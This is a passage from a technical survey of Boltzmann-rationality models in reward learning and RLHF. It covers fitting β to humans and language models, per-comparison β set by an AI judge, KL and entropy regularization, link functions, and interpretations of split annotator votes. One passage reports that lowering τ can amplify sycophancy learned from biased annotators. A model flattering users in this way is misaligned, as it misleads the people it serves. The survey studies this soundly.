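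Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the rule to nearly every kind of feedback. On their account, a person who gives feedback chooses an option $c$ from a set $C$, often without thinking of it as a choice. A grounding function $\varphi$ assigns to each option a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The person then chooses with probability

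$$P(c \mid r, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\varphi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\varphi(c'))}}.$$

Only the option set and the grounding differ between kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists several of them in this form, and the table adds emergency stops:

| Feedback | The person chooses among | The choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | all trajectories the person could carry out | the trajectory shown |
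| Comparison | two trajectories | the preferred one |
| Correction | all changes to the robot's trajectory | the trajectory after the change |
| Stop | all moments of the robot's planned trajectory | the part before the stop |

For a comparison, the general rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The rule also applies when a person can stop a robot. Suppose a robot plans three steps, and its total reward would be 0 before the first step, 1 after the first, 2 after the second and −1 after the third. With β = 1, the person stops it after the second step 64% of the time and lets it finish 3% of the time. Letting the robot finish is therefore informative too, because someone who does so probably doesn't mind the last step.

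Demonstrations need more care. Jeon and colleagues treat one as a single choice among whole trajectories, but where actions have uncertain results, nobody can pick a trajectory in advance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), therefore treat a demonstration as a series of choices between actions:

$$P(\xi \mid r, \beta) = \prod_{t} \frac{e^{\beta Q_t(s_t, a_t)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_t(s_t, b)}}.$$

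Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now plus the value of what follows, assuming the person's later choices are also noisy. It includes a bonus for keeping those choices varied.

### Measuring β with known rewards

The common formula makes it easy to combine different kinds of feedback, but researchers had usually given all of them the same β. People may find it much harder to steer a robot well than to say which of two finished trajectories was better. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether using the same β for every kind of feedback matters.

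Their method starts with calibration. The experimenter gives a person a known reward, asks for feedback that serves it, and finds the β under which that feedback was most likely. For choices $c_i$ from sets $C_i$, the slope of the log-likelihood in β is zero when

$$\sum_i r(\varphi(c_i)) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[r(\varphi(c))\big].$$

The left side is the total reward from the person's choices, and the right side is the total a logit chooser would get on average from the same sets. The person's choices therefore affect the fitted β only through the total on the left, so two people with quite different habits get the same β if their totals are equal.

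Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colors. The reward depended on the colors of the squares the agent crossed, and one move in ten went astray at random. They considered 1,000 candidate rewards, all scaled to the same overall size. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards. This feedback was enough to estimate the true β with an average error of about 0.05 for demonstrations and stops and 0.06 for comparisons.

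The simulated person then gave five more pieces of feedback about a reward that the program didn't know. The program averaged the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and planned the best behavior for that average. Ghosal and colleagues scored the result by its normalized regret,

$$1 - \frac{R_{\text{inferred}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

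$R_{\text{inferred}}$ is the true reward that the planned behavior collects, $R_{\text{true}}$ is what the best possible behavior collects, and $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random moves collect. Regret is 0 when the planned behavior does as well as the best possible behavior and 1 when it does only as well as random moves. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave clearly lower regret than the default of 1, and about the same regret as the true β. When the person was more reliable than a β of 1 implies, all three values gave about the same regret.

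Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases that no value of β could describe correctly. One simulated person both undervalued later rewards and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. Learning from this person's demonstrations gave a regret of 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting β brought no improvement for a person who was too optimistic about uncertain outcomes. When a person was extremely short-sighted, the logit rule could reproduce their behavior almost perfectly, but it could do so about equally well with any of the sampled rewards, so the true reward couldn't be identified from the behavior.

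In the user study, seven participants each saw five rewards in turn, as a list of points per color, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The demonstrations were deliberately hard because the game ran at six steps per second and the agent kept sliding in its last direction unless the player pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory had spent on each color. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. There is reason for some caution about these p-values because the 35 trials came from only seven people.

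Fitting β helped most (p = 0.0001) when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. A demonstration from a careful person carries more information than a comparison because it picks one trajectory out of very many. But a very noisy person will often demonstrate something uninformative, while a comparison can limit the choice to two options that differ in a useful way. A program that wrongly assumes β = 1 for every kind of feedback may therefore keep requesting poor demonstrations when it could request good comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is not always the best order.

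These experiments depend on people adopting a reward that the experimenter gives them. That is easy with colored squares, but it would be much harder to give an annotator a complete standard for good writing or sound advice. Annotators might also apply such a standard more or less reliably than their own.

### Why guessing too high is worse

In the simulations, assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a β. The reason is in the likelihood. Suppose a person picks $c$ from $m$ options, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. If the program assumes the value $\hat\beta$, the likelihood of the true reward is

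$$L(\hat\beta) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c'} e^{\hat\beta\,[r^*(c') - r^*(c)]}}.$$

If $c$ is the best option, no exponent is positive, so the likelihood $L$ is at least $1/m$ for every $\hat\beta$. If another option is better by $\Delta$, the sum is at least $e^{\hat\beta\Delta}$, so $L$ is at most $e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$. When the annotator makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward therefore falls at least exponentially as $\hat\beta$ grows. At $\hat\beta = 0$, the likelihood is $1/m$ for every reward, so the program keeps its prior.

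Values between 0 and the true β are safe in the same sense. The logarithm of $L$ is concave in $\hat\beta$, and its average over the person's choices is highest at the true β. The average therefore never decreases as $\hat\beta$ rises from 0 to the true β, and it stays at or above $-\log m$, its value under random choice. Above the true β, it declines without limit unless all options are equally good or the person never errs.

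For example, suppose a person makes ten comparisons. In each of them one option is better by 1, and the person's true β is 1, so about 73% of the picks should be right. Say that seven are right and three are wrong. A rival hypothesis is that all the options are equally good. If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the odds afterwards depend on the assumed β:

| Assumed β | Odds for the true reward over the rival |
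|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 5 | about 1 to 3,400 |

Setting β to a tenth of its true value wastes most of the evidence, while setting it to five times its true value makes the program assign almost all the probability to a false conclusion, because a person that reliable would almost never make three mistakes.

The bounds apply only to the true reward, and another reward can still have a higher likelihood when $\hat\beta$ is too low. Ghosal and colleagues state that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the program assumes. Their proof omits the denominator of the choice rule, and the claim is false in general. With $\hat\beta = 1$, a true gap of 0.1 gives the correct pick a probability of 52%, while another reward with a gap of 1 gives it 73% and fits better. The other reward in this example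 overstates the strength of the preference but ranks the same option first. In the simulations, assuming too low a β similarly increased the error in the inferred reward values but hardly affected regret.

All of this assumes a fixed reward scale, which the grid experiments had. RLHF reward models don't have one, so making the same error in β for every comparison only rescales the fitted reward gaps. Differences in β between comparisons can't be absorbed into the scale this way.

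### Errors that repeat

The model multiplies the likelihoods of separate choices to get their joint likelihood, which is correct only if the errors are independent. People repeat both their mistakes and their good choices more often than they would if their errors were independent.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. Most people would predict route A for the fifth day. If the reward is known to depend on length, the standard logit model still predicts route B, because past choices have no effect on its predictions.

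Whether errors are independent also matters when the reward is unknown. Suppose the logit rule gives a person who prefers route B a 20% chance of taking route A on any one day. Four independent errors in a row then have a probability of 0.16%, so a program that observes four days of A would conclude that the person probably prefers A. But if the person chose a route once and then kept to it out of habit, the probability of seeing A on all four days is still 20%, and four days provide no more evidence than one. Similarly, a thousand comparisons from an annotator with a fixed habit may contain far less information than a thousand independent ones.

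Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies. A policy here is a complete habit, with a probability for each action in each state. If $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average, then

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

The person draws one policy from this distribution and sticks to it. Each action is then evidence about the policy and so about later actions, including those in other states. Nobody can list all possible policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random vectors into policies that collect high reward and differ from one another. They then trained a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

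In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the standard logit model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other people, although the only human data it used were the player's earlier moves in the same game, which lasted under three minutes. In one example, a player kept making the same poor move in the same situation. The policy version adapted to this, while the standard model kept predicting a better move.

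The goal of the game was known, so the results are evidence about how people err but don't test reward learning. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning too, but leave that to future work. Moving through a kitchen also differs from judging two texts, though it's hard to see why annotators would have fewer habits than the game's players.

Errors can also shrink as a person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. In one version, the viewer follows the logit rule with a fixed β, using reward estimates that gradually become accurate. If the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards, they can then recover each reward by counting how often the viewer picks each option and solving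 the logit rule.

The other version assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks toward zero. The observer can still find a good option by copying the viewer's latest pick. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recovering the sizes of the rewards in this case, because a viewer who nearly always picks the best option reveals very little about how much worse the others are.

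### A separate β for each comparison

If some comparisons are less reliable than others, β can vary between them. Tiffany Horter and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, using an AI judge to decide which comparisons to trust. The judge estimates the probability $D_i$ that the response picked in comparison $i$ reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets the coefficient

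$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D_i)\big).$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets how much suspicion is acceptable, and $k$ sets how abruptly trust falls beyond it. Horter and colleagues used $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$ on the larger of their two datasets. With these values, a comparison with $D_i = 0.2$ has a β of 0.998 and one with $D_i = 0.6$ has a β of 0.002, so in practice the formula keeps some comparisons and discards others.

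The comparisons came from two collections of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biased answers. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. A typical question is the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, although it cannot be more likely than the first. Horter and colleagues paired each question's correct answer with a biased one and simulated the annotators. In the main experiment, each question appeared four times in the training data, three times with the biased answer marked as preferred and once with the correct one.

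A short calculation shows what the method has to achieve. For a single question, let $\Delta$ be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. If the correct pick has coefficient $\beta_g$ and the three biased picks have $\beta_b$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log\sigma(\beta_g \Delta) + 3\log\sigma(-\beta_b\Delta).$$

This function is concave, and its slope at $\Delta = 0$ is $(\beta_g - 3\beta_b)/2$. The correct answer therefore gets the higher reward only if $\beta_g$ is more than three times $\beta_b$. For any shared value of β across the four comparisons, the biased answer gets the higher reward.

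The results fit this calculation. After training with β fixed at 1, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the correct answer to fewer than 2% of the CogBias test questions. Other fixed values, or a random value for each question, did no better. With the judge's coefficients, the same model reached 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. Horter and colleagues also varied the share of biased labels:

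| Biased to correct labels | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. The judge's coefficients caused no significant loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The trained model scored 49.2% on BRU, compared with 9% to 10% when β was fixed. Its score was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model's, but the difference was not statistically significant because the test set had only 21 questions.

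In a further experiment on BRU, Horter and colleagues let β depend only on whether a question was likely to provoke bias, not on which answer the annotator had picked. Accuracy fell back to 9.4%. This follows from the calculation, because correct and biased picks on the same question then have the same β. The method works only when the judge can tell which answer is biased, so the judge is in effect a second annotator who can overrule the first.

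One objection is that the judge may share the annotators' bias. Language models learn from human writing, and Horter and colleagues cite evidence that they pick up human cognitive biases. A judge that gets the Linda problem wrong would lower β for the correct picks but not for the biased ones. If the labels were evenly split, that would tip the result toward the biased answer.

The experiments partly support this concern. The judge for BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. The judge for CogBias, a small Mistral model, systematically picked the wrong answer on some types of bias. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples per type with known answers to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores, which raised its accuracy to 82.2%. The method improved accuracy by at most one point on the four types of bias where the judge was still close to guessing,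 and by more than 80 points on the 21 types where the judge was right more than 85% of the time.

Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores and found that the coefficients still did more good than harm when the judge's accuracy had dropped to 57%. But unlike random noise, a shared bias would push the scores consistently in one direction. The judge could also be checked only because these questions have known answers. A comparison between two essays or two pieces of advice may have no answer key to show whether the judge has found a bias or simply disagrees with the annotator.

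### Fitting β to language models

The logit rule looks less like a psychological hypothesis when the annotator is a language model, because language models choose tokens by a rule of the same form. A language model computes a score $z_j$ for each possible next token and picks token $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature that the user sets. If the scores were proportional to the value of each answer, the model would follow the logit rule exactly, with β proportional to $1/T$.

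In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) checked how close GPT-4o-mini comes to this. They described two boxes with different mixes of red and blue balls, told the model the color of a ball drawn from one of them, and asked which box it came from. They posed 400 versions of the problem 20 times each at three temperatures. The fitted coefficient was effectively infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5, and 8.93 at 1.0. The choices became more random as the temperature rose, as expected, but the match with $1/T$ is loose, since doubling the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 should have halved the coefficient to about 6.6.

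Huang and colleagues also found that some randomness can be useful. A single answer was slightly more accurate at temperature 0, but the majority vote of three or five answers was more accurate at higher temperatures. A model at temperature 0 tends to give the same answer however close the decision is, so asking again adds little. At a higher temperature, its answers split more often when the decision is close. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' nearly perfect viewer, an AI annotator at temperature 0 therefore shows which response it prefers but not by how much.

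In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) warn against treating a fitted β as a measure of how rational a language model is, having corrected their own earlier paper that made such claims. They had seven language models play several games and fitted logit coefficients to the choices in two of them. In a bluffing game, the estimates for five models ranged from 0.53 to 1.11, while the other two models gave too few usable answers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short run by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the estimates were all about zero. GPT-4o-mini had the highest coefficient in the first game and zero in the second.

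The models cooperated in about nine out of ten rounds, yet their estimated β was zero, which is supposed to mean random choice. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration condition explains the result, because it makes the estimate zero whenever the chosen actions earn no more, on average, than random ones would under the payoffs the analyst assumed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's formula gave future cooperation only a small weight, so steady cooperation didn't count as pursuing a reward. The size of a coefficient also depends on the payoff units. All the main data came from models running at temperature 1, so the estimates mix the models' preferences with sampling randomness.

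The earlier paper reported a coefficient of 1.10 for the model Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma and described the timing of its defections as strategic. But Kimi K2 had usually used up its output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded each empty answer as a defection, and these made up 78% of the model's moves. The logit curve fit those records with no sign of a problem.

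Even for the models with usable answers, a single bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as the logit equilibrium or any other equilibrium model that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. But when they described the bluffing game in plain formal terms instead of as a story, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8% to between 65% and 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. A developer who estimates β for an AI annotator would have to estimate it again after rewriting the annotator's instructions.

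## The choice rule inside policy optimization, and when it may differ from the annotator's

Engineers could give the policy the same choice rule as the annotators, but in standard RLHF they usually aim for a policy that chooses far more consistently than the annotators do.

### Three rules for the policy

The simplest objective is average reward alone. The optimal policy then gives the highest-reward response to every prompt, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that 51% of annotators prefer to the alternative. Even if the reward model reproduces that split exactly, a policy that only maximizes reward produces the preferred response every time.

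Engineers can soften this by adding a bonus for variety, usually measured by the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$. With weight $\alpha$ on the entropy, the best policy chooses each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, which is the annotator's rule with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$.

The KL penalty already contains such a bonus. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split it into two parts:

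$$-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tau H(\pi) + \tau \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

One part rewards variety, and the other rewards text that is probable under the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues then give the parts separate weights, $\alpha$ for variety and $\tau$ for closeness to the reference. Counting the closeness term as part of the reward turns the problem back into the entropy-regularized one, so for two responses the best policy satisfies

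$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[r(A) - r(B) + \tau\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right].$$

All three rules are special cases. Here $\Delta$ is again the reward of A minus the reward of B:

| Rule | Weights | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure maximization | τ = 0, α near 0 | all to the higher reward |
| Entropy-regularized | τ = 0 | $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$ |
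| KL-regularized | α = τ | reference odds × $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ |

The entropy rule is attractive because, if engineers fit the reward with β = 1 and set $\alpha = 1$, the policy reproduces the annotators' own shares. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching and show that only a regularizer of essentially this form achieves it. But the rule spreads probability over every possible text, and bad texts vastly outnumber good ones. If one good response scores 10 points above each of a million bad ones, the policy at $\alpha = 1$ gives the good response only 2.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues address this by applying the rule only to responses that resemble natural language.

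Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tried the entropy bonus without such a restriction. They trained two small Pythia language models to write summaries, and GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference summaries. With 2.8 billion parameters, no version trained with the entropy bonus beat the model they had started from, even at very low learning rates, while a well-tuned KL penalty worked at a higher rate. A 1-billion-parameter model did reach a win rate of about 50% at a low learning rate, but it reached about the same with the bonus set to zero. (They divided the bonus by the length of the response, so this isn't quite the textbook rule.)

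The reference policy keeps the KL rule from producing gibberish, but it also makes a response's final probability depend on its initial one. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and τ = 1, but the reference policy produces B nine times as often as A. The final odds of A to B are 3 to 9, so the optimized policy chooses A only 25% of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition: the less preferred response remains more likely whenever the reference policy's log-odds in its favor exceed $\Delta/\tau$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. This could easily happen with long texts, because a text's probability is a product over all its tokens, and the probabilities of two texts can differ by a factor of thousands or more.

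Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference policy does not favor the losing response this strongly. That seems too strong for the exact optimum, where both methods give the same 3-to-9 odds. Their conclusion is more convincing for training, since the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy still gives the losing response more often.

### What a softmax policy assumes

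The usual case for the Boltzmann rule as a model of people is that people make mistakes. A policy has no need to imitate mistakes, so the rule needs a different justification there. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, looks for one in a set of axioms about how an agent should choose. (Machine learning researchers usually call the rule softmax.)

There is a conflict to resolve before the axioms can work. In expected utility theory, a random choice is worth the average of its possible outcomes, so mixing a better action with a worse one is always a loss. An entropy bonus gives the mixture extra value. Pitis's solution is to separate chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which the agent makes itself, and to apply expected utility only to chance. There are four axioms:

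1. Expected utility: the agent ranks plans that fix every action in advance, and lotteries over such plans, by their average utility.
2. Dynamic consistency: if two plans begin with the same action, the agent prefers the one with the better continuation.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in two parts. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. The probability of an action depends only on how much value the set of options would lose without it.
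4. Monotonicity, also in two parts. Better actions are more likely than worse ones, and improving an option never lowers the value of the set.

Pitis also assumes that the agent uses the same formula to value fixed plans and future states in which it will choose at random. With at least three actions, the axioms then hold exactly when the agent follows the softmax rule for some $\alpha > 0$ and values a set of options at the average reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy.

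The condition on odds produces the exponential, by nearly the same argument that took Luce's axiom to the logit rule. The condition on lost value, which Pitis calls Value IIA, produces the entropy bonus. Pitis describes it as "a strong assumption" that does much of the work, and an example shows why. Under the softmax rule a set of options with values $Q(a)$ is worth

$$V = \alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\alpha}.$$

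Removing an action that the agent takes with probability $p$ multiplies the sum by $1-p$ and so lowers the value by $-\alpha\log(1-p)$. With two equally good actions and $\alpha = 1$, removing either one lowers the value by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, although the remaining action is just as good. Under ordinary expected utility the loss would be zero. Value IIA also requires the loss to be the same whether the remaining probability is on one action or spread over fifty.

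Pitis interprets the extra value as the value of being able to choose, which makes some sense for an agent that keeps learning and might later change course. But the axioms assume this value, and Pitis concedes that they do not explain it. On this account, designers choose between softmax and plain maximization by deciding whether the agent should value its own ability to choose. A chatbot that answers a prompt once has little use for that ability. Its developers may want varied answers for the users' sake, but that is a separate argument, and it doesn't require measuring variety by entropy. The axioms also do not determine $\alpha$, so they give no reason to set the policy's randomness equal to the annotators'.

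Debreu's objection to the axiom about odds, which concerns near-duplicates, matters for text. Suppose a policy has eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the one distinct response 9%. Pitis suggests grouping similar responses and choosing between groups first, but notes that nobody seems to have developed this for RLHF. Adding a reference policy multiplies the odds for each pair by a fixed factor, so a generalized version of the axiom still holds and the same weakness remains.

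### Only reward divided by τ matters

Comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward scale. Pitis points out that the policy's rule has a similar redundancy, because multiplying both the reward and τ by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. Searching over both the reward scale and τ therefore wastes effort, and a value such as τ = 0.1 means little without knowing the reward scale.

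The usual convention, β = 1, fixes the scale by making the reward gap equal to the log-odds of the vote. If A wins a share $p$ of its comparisons and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the KL rule becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

The annotators' true β has dropped out. Only the vote and τ remain, and for the 75% example the odds of 3 to 1 are simply raised to the power $1/\tau$:

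| τ | A wins 51% of comparisons | A wins 75% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% A | 75% A |
| 0.5 | 52% A | 90% A |
| 0.1 | 60% A | 59,049 to 1 for A |
| 0.01 | 98% A | about $5 \times 10^{47}$ to 1 for A |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, standard RLHF therefore aims for nearly pure maximization even when annotators are almost evenly split. The exact figures hold only if nobody rescales the reward afterwards. If an engineer halves all the rewards to stabilize training, a setting of τ = 0.1 has the effect of τ = 0.2, and the odds in the 75% example fall to 243 to 1.

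Pure maximization avoids the scale problem. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved this for a robot that infers a person's reward from noisy orders by maximum likelihood and then takes the best action. Assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so the best action doesn't change. The result does not hold for a robot that also uses a prior, because β affects how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. For a KL-regularized policy, the wrong β acts like the wrong τ.

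*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's single coefficient, βτ, has two opposing effects. In theory, a smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from the reference. But the coefficient also multiplies the size of each training update, so a very small one leaves the policy almost where it started. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and tried four coefficients. At 0.0005 the policy barely moved. Its divergence from the reference was largest at 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and fell to 0.54 at 0.01. More elaborate optimizers hide part of the coefficient's effect on update size, and a higher learning rate can partly make up for it. The odds in the table are therefore a target that an actual training run can stop well short of.

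### The shape of the link function

A link function, such as the logistic curve or Thurstone's normal curve, turns a reward gap into a choice probability. Its inverse turns a vote share into a reward gap, and the two curves give different relative gaps for lopsided votes. The gap for a 99% vote is 4.2 times the gap for a 75% vote under the logistic curve ($\ln 99$ against $\ln 3$), and 3.4 times under the normal curve.

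The choice of curve matters because a policy learns habits that affect many prompts at once. If it could treat every pair separately, the choice would hardly matter, since both curves give the same response the higher reward. Suppose a habit, such as opening with a short summary, wins 99% of comparisons on one prompt in five and only 25% on the other four, so it loses about 60% of comparisons overall. Under the logistic curve, the habit gains 4.60 on the first prompt and loses 4 × 1.10 on the others. This raises the average reward, so even a pure maximizer adopts the habit. Under the normal curve, the same votes give a gain of 2.33 and a loss of 4 × 0.67, so the habit lowers the average reward.

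Paired choices barely distinguish the two curves, so engineers can easily assume the wrong one. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link function can bias the rewards and misalign the policy, and develops methods that work without knowing the link. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports a direct test in which most algorithms performed significantly worse when they assumed a logistic link but the true link was linear. The performance of a method that used only the direction of each estimated preference changed little.

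The logistic curve causes the most trouble when preferences are nearly unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it rewards a small increase in a preference probability near 100% as much as a large increase from 50%. Going from 50% to 75% adds 1.10 to the reward gap, and so does going from 99% to about 99.7%. At 100% the gap is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by τ, the weight of the KL penalty, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, however large τ is.

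Unanimous data are common even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all pick A about half the time, and a pair labeled by only one annotator is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this than DPO because a reward model's scores stay finite in practice. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model. Stopping training early helps, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the objective.

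The proposed remedy, IPO, uses the win rate instead of its log-odds. It scores each response by how often it beats one drawn at random from the policy that supplied the comparisons. If that policy gives A and B equally often and everyone prefers A, then A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25 (a response counts as beating itself half the time). The gap is 0.5, and with equal reference odds, τ = 0.1 gives odds of about 148 to 1. If 75% prefer A, the gap is 0.25 and the odds are about 12 to 1. The penalty therefore still limits the policy when the vote is unanimous, though one could ask why a win rate should measure value better than its log-odds.

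### Three readings of a 75% vote

How sharp the policy should be depends on why A won 75% of the time, and the vote itself doesn't contain that information.

If everyone thinks A is better and each annotator picks B by mistake one time in four, the policy should always give A, since giving B a quarter of the time only repeats the mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this kind of gain in chess. They trained models to imitate games between players rated no higher than a set limit, then sampled moves at a very low temperature, so that a model nearly always played its most probable move. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote that cancels individual blunders, and they prove that, in their idealized setting, imitation without lowering the temperature can never beat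 the best of the imitated players. But a model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect with less diverse data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of gain requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

If B is the better response, and three in four annotators pick A because of a shared bias such as a weakness for flattery, the policy should always give B. With equal reference odds, no value of τ achieves this, and lowering τ makes the policy give A more often, an effect that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes. The bias has to be corrected earlier, in the model of how annotators choose.

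Or perhaps nobody made a mistake, and 75% of people want A while 25% want B. The best policy then finds out which kind of user it is serving. If it can't, there is a real conflict between pleasing the most people and representing everyone. The table shows what share of answers would suit the user in each case, if the users are like the annotators:

| Why A won 75% | Always A | 75% A, 25% B | Best policy |
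|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste, random slips | 100% | 75% | Always A |
| Shared bias | 0% | 25% | Always B |
| Population split 75 to 25 | 75% | 62.5% | A or B, depending on the user |

Copying the annotators' shares is never the best policy here. Even for a split population, it suits fewer users than always giving A, because it sometimes gives B to people who want A and A to people who want B. Proportional answers therefore need another justification, and Slocum and colleagues offer one. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which the answers split 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent. A model that gives the leading answer 99% of the time misrepresents public opinion, and many users may take that answer as settled. Xiao and colleagues call sharpening an "algorithmic bias", which is fair if annotators' votes differ because their tastes differ, but not if they differ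 because of mistakes. Their method reduced the gap between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% to 41%, but this doesn't establish that users need the two to match.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a set of reward functions, each with its own policy, instead of a single compromise policy. The set is learned so that the share of functions that score A above B matches the share of annotators who prefer A. In the example, three in four functions would score A higher.

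Variety can also help when everyone has the same goal. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, and only the less popular technique works. A policy that keeps the 40% share has over a 99% chance of trying that technique at least once in ten attempts. With τ = 0.1 and equal reference odds, the chance falls to about 16%. This is a reason to keep some randomness when a user can check several attempts, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single answer.

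More data could separate some of these cases. If annotators see the same pair again later, people who make random errors will repeat their own pick only 62.5% of the time, whereas people with firm but different tastes will nearly always repeat it. A shared bias is harder to detect because it can be just as stable as a taste, so researchers need an independent check on which response is better. They can't run any of these tests on a dataset with one anonymous pick per pair. Slocum and colleagues mention a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and say that researchers attribute much of it to random noise. They accept that sharpening helps remove such noise, and their experiments gave the best results at a setting between the standard KL rule and full proportionality.

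### Two related problems

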